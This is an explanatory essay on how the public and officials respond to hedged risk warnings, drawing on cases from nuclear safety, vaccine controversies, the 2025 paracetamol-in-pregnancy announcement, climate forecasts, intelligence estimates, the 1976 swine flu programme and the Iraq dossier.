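Recording whether a forecast's condition is being met is useful long before the outcome arrives. Glen Peters and Robbie Andrew have updated a 2012 chart of actual emissions against the standard scenarios every year, so anyone could see emissions falling below RCP8.5 decades before 2100. The new scenarios should be easier to track, because they start from current policies and suppose that governments keep, strengthen or weaken them. But their developers assign them no probabilities and warn against treating even the medium one as most likely. Researchers will eventually be able to check how much warming followed from a given path of emissions, but they won't be able to score the developers on which path was likely. A reader who wants the overall chance of 3°C has to estimate the odds of each policy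 herself.

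## How have publics reacted to uncertain warnings about nuclear power and vaccines?

Few people score forecasts this way. Most react to a warning when they hear it, and consider who issued it, what kind of danger it describes and whether the people in charge seem to be hiding something. Records of such reactions to nuclear power and vaccines go back decades. Many of the official statements in these cases were hedged reassurances, and people can drop the hedges from a reassurance as easily as from a warning.

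### Signals, relays and ripples

A small accident sometimes does more damage to an industry than a deadly one. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to explain why in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. A signal, such as an accident or a report of pollution, passes through relays, which they call "amplification stations": scientists, the agencies that manage the danger, journalists, campaigners, and people's friends and colleagues. At each relay, people take in only part of the information, interpret it with rules of thumb, attach values to it and check their interpretation with those around them. Then they decide what to do and pass on a new message. The triclosan chains reproduced one kind of relay, ordinary conversation.

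People's responses to a danger can also affect producers and plants that had no part in it. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25%, regardless of who had made it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, probably killed nobody through radiation, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to reactors around the world.

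How much alarm an event causes depends partly on what it seems to reveal. A deadly train crash may cause little alarm because people think they understand trains, while a minor reactor accident can cause a great deal if people conclude that engineers don't understand reactors. Reassurance can backfire in the same way. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that if regulators call a contaminant in drinking water a very low risk compared with others, residents may infer that the regulators don't care who gets hurt.

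The framework is more useful for describing reactions afterwards than for predicting them. It covers weakened signals as well as strengthened ones, and Kasperson and colleagues use it to explain why people worried so little about smoking and indoor radon. A researcher can attribute an outcry over a chemical leak to heavy news coverage, or the lack of one to familiarity. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that any power to predict "must await the test of time".

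It is also unclear what grows. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, asks whether the coverage is out of proportion to the danger or the danger itself has increased. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk separate from people's experience of it, yet they need experts' estimates to call a reaction surprising. Renn, Burns and colleagues partly tested the idea in 1992 by comparing 128 hazardous events. They found that public reactions depended more on how many people an event had exposed to danger than on how many it had killed or injured, a pattern that can at least be checked against new cases.

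### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups estimated that nuclear power would cause the fewest deaths of all 30 in an average year. They expected roughly a hundred times as many deaths from it in a disastrous year.

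In a 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, Slovic grouped the characteristics behind such rankings into two main factors. The first is dread, which is highest for dangers people cannot control, did not choose and think could kill many people at once. The second is unfamiliarity, which is highest for dangers that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a danger, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

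People can dread a hazard without misreading its probability. Someone who thinks losing a whole town at once is worse than losing the same number of people in scattered accidents can accept the engineers' figures and still oppose a nuclear plant, and a lower figure may not change her mind. Dread also explains less about individuals than suggested by the early studies, which mostly compared average ratings of different hazards. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2000 that such ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individual people find a hazard.

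Vaccines are familiar and cannot cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear accident, but parents have to decide whether to vaccinate their children. In experiments that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, many people would not vaccinate a child unless the vaccine was much less likely to kill than the disease. They seemed to feel more responsible for harm they caused than for harm they failed to prevent.

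### One chance in 5 billion

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the odds of accidents at American nuclear plants. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent three years tracing the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core. No US commercial plant had yet released significant radioactivity, so the team had to calculate the odds rather than count accidents. The executive summary compared the result with familiar dangers:

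| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Drowning | 1 in 30,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear plants | 1 in 5 billion |

The summary did contain qualifications. Notes under its graphs gave the uncertainty as a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths. A footnote said that the graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident. The text covered later cancers separately and predicted that even a large accident would cause too few to detect easily among the normal cases.

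A reader who found the notes would still have felt reassured. Even if both factors raised the estimated risk, it would go from one chance in 5 billion to one in 250 million, still far lower than the risk from lightning. The larger problem was that the stated uncertainty was too small.

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and the commission appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. The study's team had few data and had dealt poorly with events such as fires, which can disable several safety systems at once. On the other hand, it had given operators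 too little credit for improvising in an emergency.

The panel was harsher about the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest of the report. Lewis and colleagues found that it was aimed at the public, in "a generally soothing tone", rather than at the decision-makers such summaries normally serve. They also found that it didn't adequately describe the uncertainties or the full consequences of an accident. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, traces this to the Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study. Its officials were promoting nuclear power and wanted to convince people that accidents were very unlikely.

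The commission had praised the study on publication as "a soundly based and impressive work". In January 1979, the commission's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. But it supported using the study's method more widely, for instance to compare reactor designs. From then on, staff could send out the summary only with a copy of the panel's criticism.

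Television viewers heard a simpler version on the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, which opened with the news that the government had called some of its own reassurance "unfounded", giving opponents of nuclear energy a psychological boost. The word was fair, but a viewer could easily take it to mean "false". Lewis explained on the programme that his panel had not shown the risk to be higher or lower than the study estimated. The electricity industry's research institute argued, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the study had most likely overestimated the danger.

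The Three Mile Island accident happened about ten weeks after the commission's statement. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as important causes of meltdowns. Engineers became more interested in the study's methods, and public opposition to nuclear power grew. The two events were so close together that polls cannot isolate the withdrawal's effect on public trust.

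### "No immediate effect" at Fukushima

After the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, told the public several times that the radiation levels would have no immediate effect on health. That December, the government's investigation committee pointed out that some people took the phrase to mean they had nothing to worry about, while others took it as a warning that they would fall ill later.

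The second reading was sensible, because a spokesman who expected no effect at all would have had no reason to say "immediate". Edano told parliament that November that he had used the phrase seven times in 39 press conferences over the first two weeks, five of them about food and drink. Officials had found radioactive material in milk, for example, and the safety limit assumed that someone would drink such milk for a year. The reassurance therefore depended on how much people drank and for how long, which the word "immediate" suggested but did not state.

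Residents had other reasons for distrust. The government had been slow to release its projections of where the fallout would go, and the plant's operator did not confirm a meltdown until May. In the health survey that Fukushima prefecture began the following winter, around 60% of respondents from the evacuated areas thought radiation was likely to harm the next generation.

Ten years after the Fukushima accident, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation had found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation exposure, and it expected no detectable rise in disease. Many residents had therefore feared more harm than the evidence later supported, but in March 2011 nobody could have given them reliable figures for their own doses. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) describes how low-level radiation has long worried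 the public more than technical experts.

### A caveat in the paper, advice at the press conference

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders. The parents of eight linked the onset to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. "We did not prove an association," the researchers wrote. But at a press conference at London's Royal Free Hospital, Wakefield said he could not support the combined vaccine and that children should have three separate ones. The paper contained no such advice, and the medical school's dean told the same journalists that parents should keep using MMR.

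The share of children in England who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from 91% in 1997–98 to 80% in 2003–04. Uptake of the diphtheria and tetanus vaccines stayed around 94%, so parents had not turned against vaccines in general.

The timing suggests that the press conference was only part of the cause. Uptake was still 87% in 2000–01, so about two-thirds of the decline came later, when newspapers were covering the dispute heavily and Prime Minister Tony Blair would not say whether his baby son had received the vaccine. In a 2002 survey by Cardiff University researchers, just over half of the public thought that, because the media had given both sides equal coverage, the evidence for each must be equally strong. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine. A parent who believed that the evidence was evenly balanced had some reason to wait. By then the paper's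 caveat that no link had been proved could hardly have helped, because readers already knew that but didn't know how much evidence there was against a link.

The caveat also made the paper look more careful than it was. Wakefield had not disclosed that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers were paying him, and investigators later found that he had misreported the children's histories. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the suggestion of a link in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

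### When precaution looks like a confession

Thimerosal is a preservative that contains mercury. In 1999 US officials added up the amounts in the recommended infant vaccines and found that some babies could receive more mercury than one federal guideline allowed. The guideline was for a different form of mercury, which the body clears more slowly. In July the Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics said they had no evidence of harm, but they asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal as soon as possible and suggested delaying the first hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers did not carry the virus.

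Some hospitals went further than the statement and stopped vaccinating all newborns, including babies at high risk. They missed the most important part of the advice, the exception for babies whose mothers were infected with hepatitis B. One such baby, in Michigan, did not get the vaccine and died of the disease. A thimerosal-free version became available within two months, but some hospitals were slow to resume vaccination.

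Many parents also asked why anyone would hurry to remove a harmless ingredient, a fair question because officials usually act on dangers they believe in. In experiments on mobile phone radiation published in 2005, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz similarly found that telling people about precautionary measures made them more worried. Campaigners later blamed thimerosal for autism, a theory that a US Institute of Medicine review rejected in 2004. Still, national uptake of most other childhood vaccines stayed high after the statement.

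### Pausing vaccines in a pandemic

In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks but that it could not rule out a link to the clots. In YouGov polls taken around then, 55% of Germans and 61% of the French thought the vaccine unsafe, much higher shares than a month earlier. In Britain, which did not pause the vaccine, 77% still thought it safe. Opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed in all three countries.

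US authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April, after nearly 7 million doses and six reported cases of a rare clotting disorder. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. The health research organization KFF then found that 46% of Americans were confident in that vaccine's safety, compared with 69% each for Pfizer's and Moderna's.

It is less clear whether the US pause put people off vaccination altogether. Average daily vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million in the week the pause began and fell to about 2 million within a month. But the most eager adults had already had their first dose by then, and Johnson & Johnson had supplied only a small share of the total. King and colleagues surveyed about 5 million US adults through Facebook and found that the share reluctant to be vaccinated fell from about a quarter in January to a sixth in May. The pause may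 have slowed this decline, but it evidently didn't reverse it.

Denmark abandoned both vaccines that spring. Its authorities were unusually open about the drawbacks, which may have helped preserve trust. By early 2022, over 80% of the population was fully vaccinated.

Avoiding the paused vaccines was often reasonable. When the US pause ended, officials had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting disorder, all in women, with a rate of about 7 per million doses among women under 50. A 30-year-old American who could get Pfizer's vaccine that same week lost nothing by choosing it instead. People in poorer countries often could not get another vaccine so soon. The Democratic Republic of the Congo delayed its AstraZeneca campaign after the European pauses, and in late April gave up 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses so that other countries could use them before they expired.

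### A hedged letter and a blunt president

On 22 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to doctors that using the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen, often sold in the US as Tylenol) in pregnancy "may be associated" with a higher risk of autism. The letter, signed by the agency's commissioner (Makary 2025, *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy*), added that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that some studies had contrary findings. The FDA advised doctors to consider minimizing the drug's use for routine low fevers, but also to bear in mind that it was the safest over-the-counter option in pregnancy. In its press release, the agency left the choice to parents and noted that high fevers can endanger the child.

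At the White House that day, President Trump told pregnant women "Don't take Tylenol" around a dozen times, according to Newsday (2025). He also urged them to "fight like hell not to take" it, though Good Morning America reports that he acknowledged they might have to at some point. Makary, who wrote the letter, also departed from its wording. He told Fox News there was overwhelming evidence that the drug caused such disorders, according to news reports cited by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

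Some journalists kept the caveat. Neergaard (2025) put it in her headline the next morning, *FDA asks doctors to minimize Tylenol in pregnancy*. But according to CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*, online searches combining the drug with autism and pregnancy rose by 1,322% over two weeks, which suggests that many people were looking for more information.

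Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett used records from more than 1,600 US hospitals to study emergency department orders of Tylenol after the White House's autism warning. They compared orders up to 7 December with the number expected from earlier trends. According to HealthDay, the data covered 88,857 visits by pregnant patients. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that orders for these patients were about 10% below expectations over the whole period. The drop was 16% in the first month and reached 20% in the third week, which implies that it shrank to about 6 or 7% after the first month. Orders for comparable women who were not pregnant did not change, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026), so a general shortage or change in habits is an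 unlikely explanation.

The announcement is the most plausible cause, but the study cannot prove this or show whether people were responding to the president or the letter. Doctors who followed the letter exactly would have ordered somewhat less of the drug for low fevers. A fall in orders for women with high fevers would be more worrying. The study did not measure how patients fared.

*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, compares the episode to the MMR controversy and argues that the announcement misrepresented the best evidence. That evidence comes largely from comparing siblings, one exposed to the drug before birth and the other not, which reduces the influence of shared genes and upbringing. Cunningham (2026) reports in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* that another such comparison has since found no link.

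### Turning "not ruled out" into an argument

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to tell parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. A saved copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* cites studies showing "no link" between the two. On 19 November 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, the agency rewrote the page to say that this was "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* explains that the old heading stayed, with an asterisk, because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy.

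No study can rule out every possible effect, but it can limit how large an undetected effect could be. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found that those who had received MMR were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The data therefore fit anything from 15% fewer diagnoses to 2% more. Because that range includes a reduction, the new page's reasoning would also imply that the claim that MMR does not prevent autism isn't evidence-based.

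The new wording has some basis. Most of the large studies covered MMR or thimerosal, and in 2012 the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to judge whether the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine affects autism. The old page's unqualified "no link" omitted that the evidence was stronger for some vaccines than for others. But a gap in the research on one vaccine isn't evidence that it causes harm. A Danish study of 1.2 million children found no increase in autism with more exposure to aluminium, an ingredient in many infant vaccines.

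Polls since then cannot isolate the effect of the new page, because the government also cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. In February, weeks after that change, KFF (2026) found trust in the CDC at its lowest since the pandemic. By June only half of adults trusted its recommendations (PBS News, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, 2026). Republican voters were the only group whose trust had risen over the year, from 63% to 67%. *New poll on vaccines and autism* (Simpson, 2026) describes an August poll in which 68% of adults rejected a link between vaccines and autism. The other 32% believed in one or were unsure, a larger share than in 2021.

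That summer, Trump blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to how children receive them, though Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*). One of the changes was to split MMR into three separate vaccines, as Wakefield had recommended in 1998. In October, KFF (2026) found that about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children, although confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines remained high among supporters of both parties.

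## How do policymakers read uncertain warnings?

When researchers showed climate negotiators a set of forecasts, most negotiators stayed close to what they already believed. In two well-documented decisions, on swine flu in 1976 and Iraq in 2002, officials turned hedged warnings into near certainty. Officials should read warnings better than parents or patients do, because they have staff to explain the caveats and can call the people who wrote the warnings.

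### Climate negotiators in Paris

In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues report interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Each person gave a probability for each of four ranges of warming by 2100 (under 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and over 4°C), assuming that countries kept the pledges they had made for the conference. The median probability for staying under 2°C was 8%. The conference later adopted a goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C.

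The researchers then showed everyone one possible path for emissions after 2030, roughly flat to the end of the century, and the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. They asked for the four probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path. About 19% of the policymakers copied the models' figures almost exactly, and 18% repeated their first answers in all four ranges. The researchers also measured the distance between sets of probabilities. The average policymaker's answers started 0.41 away from the models' figures and ended 0.32 away, closing only about a fifth of the gap. People's second answers were much closer to their own first answers, at an average distance of 0.21.

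Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without private knowledge of the models should have adopted the forecasts, but this seems too strict. Thirty models can share an error, so a careful person might reasonably give extreme outcomes more weight than the models did. Some policymakers may also have ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given, and answered with their own view of what governments would do. What looked like resistance to the forecast would then partly be the result of answering a different question.

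Only 18% of the policymakers gave four first-round probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest. They report that leaving out the policymakers whose answers were rescaled did not change the main findings.

A comparison with students suggests that policymakers' jobs affect how they respond to the models. In Rotterdam the following May, the team repeated the main parts of the experiment with 113 business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock negotiation. The students began with similar beliefs but moved closer to the models than the policymakers had, and 25% copied them almost exactly. The students' median confidence in their first answers was 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the policymakers. Among the policymakers in Paris, negotiators ended further from the models than the others did. They may have been reluctant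 to give a stranger figures that departed from their country's position, which the students were only acting out.

The policymakers saw the forecasts in one of three randomly assigned formats. One was a box covering the middle 90% of the models' results, another added dots for the models outside the box, and the last showed a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move their probabilities toward the forecasts. But that format had no reliable advantage on other measures, such as the overall distance from the models, and made no difference to the students, so the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Policymakers rated all three formats about equally credible, so the dots probably didn't work by making the forecasts seem more trustworthy.

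Todesco wrote in *It's Hard to Affect Policymakers with Climate Science Information*, an article for Bocconi University, that climate forecasts hardly changed policymakers' beliefs, but at least 61% of them revised theirs toward the forecasts. Policymakers who ignore the models don't necessarily play down the danger, because those who were already pessimistic stay pessimistic. Representatives of vulnerable countries and emerging economies gave warming of over 4°C a higher probability than representatives of rich countries did.

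### Good results and wide margins of error

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, varied the evidence, whereas the Paris experiment showed everyone the same forecasts. They recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were split almost equally between researchers and practitioners, such as the banks' operational staff.

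Participants considered an invented programme of cash payments or school meals and gave probabilities for how much it would raise school enrolment. They then saw two invented study results, which included a figure well above or well below their own estimate, and gave their probabilities again. Some saw narrow confidence intervals around the results, some saw wide ones and some saw none. A simple formula describes how far someone moves:

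new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the weight on the new result. For someone who follows the rules of probability, and whose uncertainty has the usual bell shape, it is

*k* = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a study finds 5 points. If the study's standard deviation is also 1 point, *k* is 0.5 and her estimate should rise to 4. If it is 2 points, the variance is four times as large, *k* falls to 0.2, and her estimate should rise only to 3.4. With variance neglect, she adjusts her estimate by more similar amounts in the two cases than she should.

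Good news roughly doubled the odds that people would give the new result more than half the weight. The evidence for variance neglect was weaker, reaching statistical significance in only one of three tests. The answers were also noisy, with only 55% implying a *k* between 0 and 1, the range in which an estimate falls between the old belief and the new result.

To judge how much the two biases matter, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six studies. She ended up expecting an effect of 4.5 points, about 9% more than the 4.1 that the evidence and her starting beliefs supported. She was also too confident, with a 95% range 31% narrower than it should have been. Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in them, despite knowing less about such programmes. But in the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how they handled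 new evidence.

People responded to uncertainty when allocating real money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one participant's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals around the results for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

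Confidence intervals may be part of the problem. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, people offered more for a study with a 99% interval than for the same study with a 95% interval, although both intervals convey the same information. They responded more sensibly to sample sizes. If officials respond similarly, the council might learn more from the dam engineers' "40 similar dams" than from a range of 2% to 30%.

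This evidence concerns the benefits of programmes, not dangers. "Good news" meant that a programme worked better than expected, and an official may want her programme to succeed without wanting to believe that a dam is safe. Research on the public has not firmly established whether people find reassuring news about dangers easier to accept.

### Numbers, words and overconfidence

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author later said the phrase was meant to be read as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed within days.

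Intelligence agencies have preferred to express probability in words, partly for fear that numbers would tempt leaders into rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers have this effect on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers. In one scenario, Islamic State was holding three American aid workers hostage. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a compound in Syria, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. The officials then rated their support for a rescue on a seven-point scale, and their support for waiting for more information.

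Numbers did not increase support for action in either sample. Among the 208 officials in the main sample, who judged the rescue and two other scenarios, numbers lowered support for action by a negligible 0.1 points. In a second sample of 199, who judged only the rescue, numbers lowered support for action from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

Some of that caution may come from how the researchers translated the words into numbers. One group read that the raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians, while the other read that there was a 35% chance of it. But a survey cited in the paper found that people ordinarily take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, and "likely" and "very likely" to mean slightly more than the numbers the researchers substituted for them. The officials who read words were therefore probably picturing a safer and more promising raid than those who read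 numbers. This would be a good argument for using numbers, but it doesn't show that numbers make people think harder about risk.

Officials who made estimates themselves were somewhat less accurate when they used numbers instead of words. They were asked how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. Estimates given as percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those chosen from a list of words, and their accuracy was 14% worse. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of this loss of accuracy, and among the better half the difference was not significant.

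Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, expanded this work to 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made over 63,000 such judgments. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% every time. They were also overconfident when they used words, as only 68% of the statements they called "almost certain" were true.

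Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a claim they were asked about was true. In one experiment, half of them estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State, and half estimated the reverse. The two averages should sum to about 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind the sum was 110%. Friedman suggests this happens because it is easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. American analysts who asked in 2002 whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium may have made this mistake. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and there was evidence of that at the time. The analysts might have been less sure if they had estimated the chances of centrifuges, rockets and other uses together.

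Overconfidence of this kind looks easy to reduce. Officials made more accurate judgments when they first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been, almost entirely because they became more cautious. But a quick survey measures first impressions, which formal procedures may correct. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts were underconfident.

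### How a possibility became a forecast

In February 1976 doctors identified a new influenza virus, similar to one found in pigs, at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It had infected more than 200 recruits and killed one. Experts feared a relative of the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what the US government did next, at the request of the man who became health secretary the following year. Their chapter *Cooper Endorses* traces the warning upward over five days in March:

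| Date | Source | Danger as stated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Members of the vaccine advisory committee | 2% to 20% chance of epidemic spread, mostly unspoken |
| 13 March | Memo by David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a senior health official, to Health Secretary David Mathews | Probability "unknown" |
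| 15 March | Mathews to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |

Hindsight may have lowered the committee members' figures, since they gave them to Neustadt and Fineberg after the pandemic had failed to arrive, but the change is still striking. Mathews wrote that "there is evidence" of a coming epidemic, but he had dropped any doubt about how deadly it would be. The advisers had not equated an epidemic with a repeat of 1918, and at least one expected something fairly mild. If the chance of spread and the chance that a spreading virus would be as deadly as in 1918 were each 2%, the chance of a second 1918 was one in 2,500. If each was 20%, it was one in 25.

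When Mathews asked for the probability, the answer was "unknown". He later explained that this had to mean more than zero, which was "enough for action". He thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the odds had been only "two or five percent". Dickson recalled that the risk did not seem at all remote to Mathews. A number would have given him something to question. But according to Neustadt and Fineberg's later chapter *Reflections*, Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give one. They thought it unprofessional to offer laymen a figure based on judgment instead of laboratory evidence.

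The government may have had good reason to buy vaccine even if an epidemic was very unlikely. If a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have killed a million people, a one in 2,500 chance of it amounts to 400 expected deaths. The programme's estimated cost was $134 million, or $335,000 for each of those lives if the vaccine had saved them all. It would have saved fewer, and it had risks of its own, but policymakers could still think it worth buying without believing that an epidemic was coming.

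In 1976, manufacturers needed an early order for swine flu vaccine because they grew the virus in eggs. The decision to vaccinate the whole population depended more on certainty, and it could have waited for a second outbreak. A memo from David Sencer, the director of the CDC, set the same two-week deadline for both decisions. Paul O'Neill, deputy director of the budget office, later summed up the White House view as "why decide twice?" Officials in his office suspected a "cooked-up job", but they challenged the cost estimates rather than the odds of a pandemic.

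President Ford announced that month that the government would vaccinate everyone. No further outbreak came, but Ford had no grounds for changing course as long as Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was unknown. Russell Alexander, a committee member, had in effect asked what evidence would change the plan, and nobody had answered him. According to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, about 40 million of some 200 million Americans had received the vaccine by the end of the year. Officials suspended the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

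Sencer and Millar both worked on the 1976 programme. Decades later, when newspapers and senators were suggesting that another pandemic was overdue, they remarked that the idea might become "a political fact" whether or not it became a scientific one.

### The dossier on Iraq

The caveats about swine flu were dropped before the warnings reached decision-makers. In the case of Iraq, the top of the British government received the caveats, but the public did not.

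In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, described its information on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". That September, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in his foreword to the published dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He told Parliament the same day that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The Butler review criticized the dossier for leaving out caveats and concluded that it had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them.

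The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence officials took this to mean short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier also left out this qualification, and some newspapers suggested that British bases in Cyprus were in danger. Butler's team thought the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it was believed to refer to.

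Restoring the caveats would have made the dossier more honest but not correct, because the committee itself had wrongly judged that Iraq had such weapons. A reader who knew the evidence was patchy would have had more reason to ask for further inspections, but could still have accepted the conclusion.

### Why beliefs stayed put while warnings hardened

Fear of blame explains much of the swine flu decision, since Mathews gave it as his reason. It explains his wording less well, because he could have told the budget director that a 5% chance of a million deaths was too high to ignore. Officials also get blamed for false alarms. Fineberg told WNYC Studios that decisions like this have a "damned if you do, damned if you don't character". In some offices, fear of being blamed for a false alarm could as easily make analysts too timid.

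When a decision is yes or no, such as whether a budget director releases money, an official who wants a yes has a reason to write "will" instead of "may". But leaders can say yes while admitting they are unsure. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) describes how intelligence officials disagreed in 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60%, and some analysts put it at 40%. President Obama ordered a raid on the compound anyway, and said a week later that it had been "a 55-45 situation".

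Staff who summarize research for officials may drop its caveats. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior officials often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like the participants in their experiment. But Mathews had heard the word "unknown" in person, rather than through a summary, an hour or two before he wrote his note.

Distrust of models could justify some of the caution in Paris, since the policymakers rated the forecasts only moderately credible, at about 4.6 out of 7. Negotiators also know better than most people how often governments break promises, but the researchers had asked them to judge only how the climate would respond, a question on which most negotiators have no special expertise. The experiment can't show whether the caution came from distrust, overconfidence or loyalty to a national position.

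Prior beliefs can lead policymakers to discount a warning or to treat it as more certain than it is. The policymakers in Paris already had views about warming, and the forecasts changed them only slightly. In 1976, when Dickson mentioned swine flu at Mathews' staff meeting, the officials began telling stories about the 1918 pandemic. Cooper had grown up hearing about that pandemic from his father, a doctor. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, so many governments expected it to be hiding them again. People who expect a catastrophe may overlook weaknesses in new evidence for it, just as people with settled views can overlook strong evidence against them.

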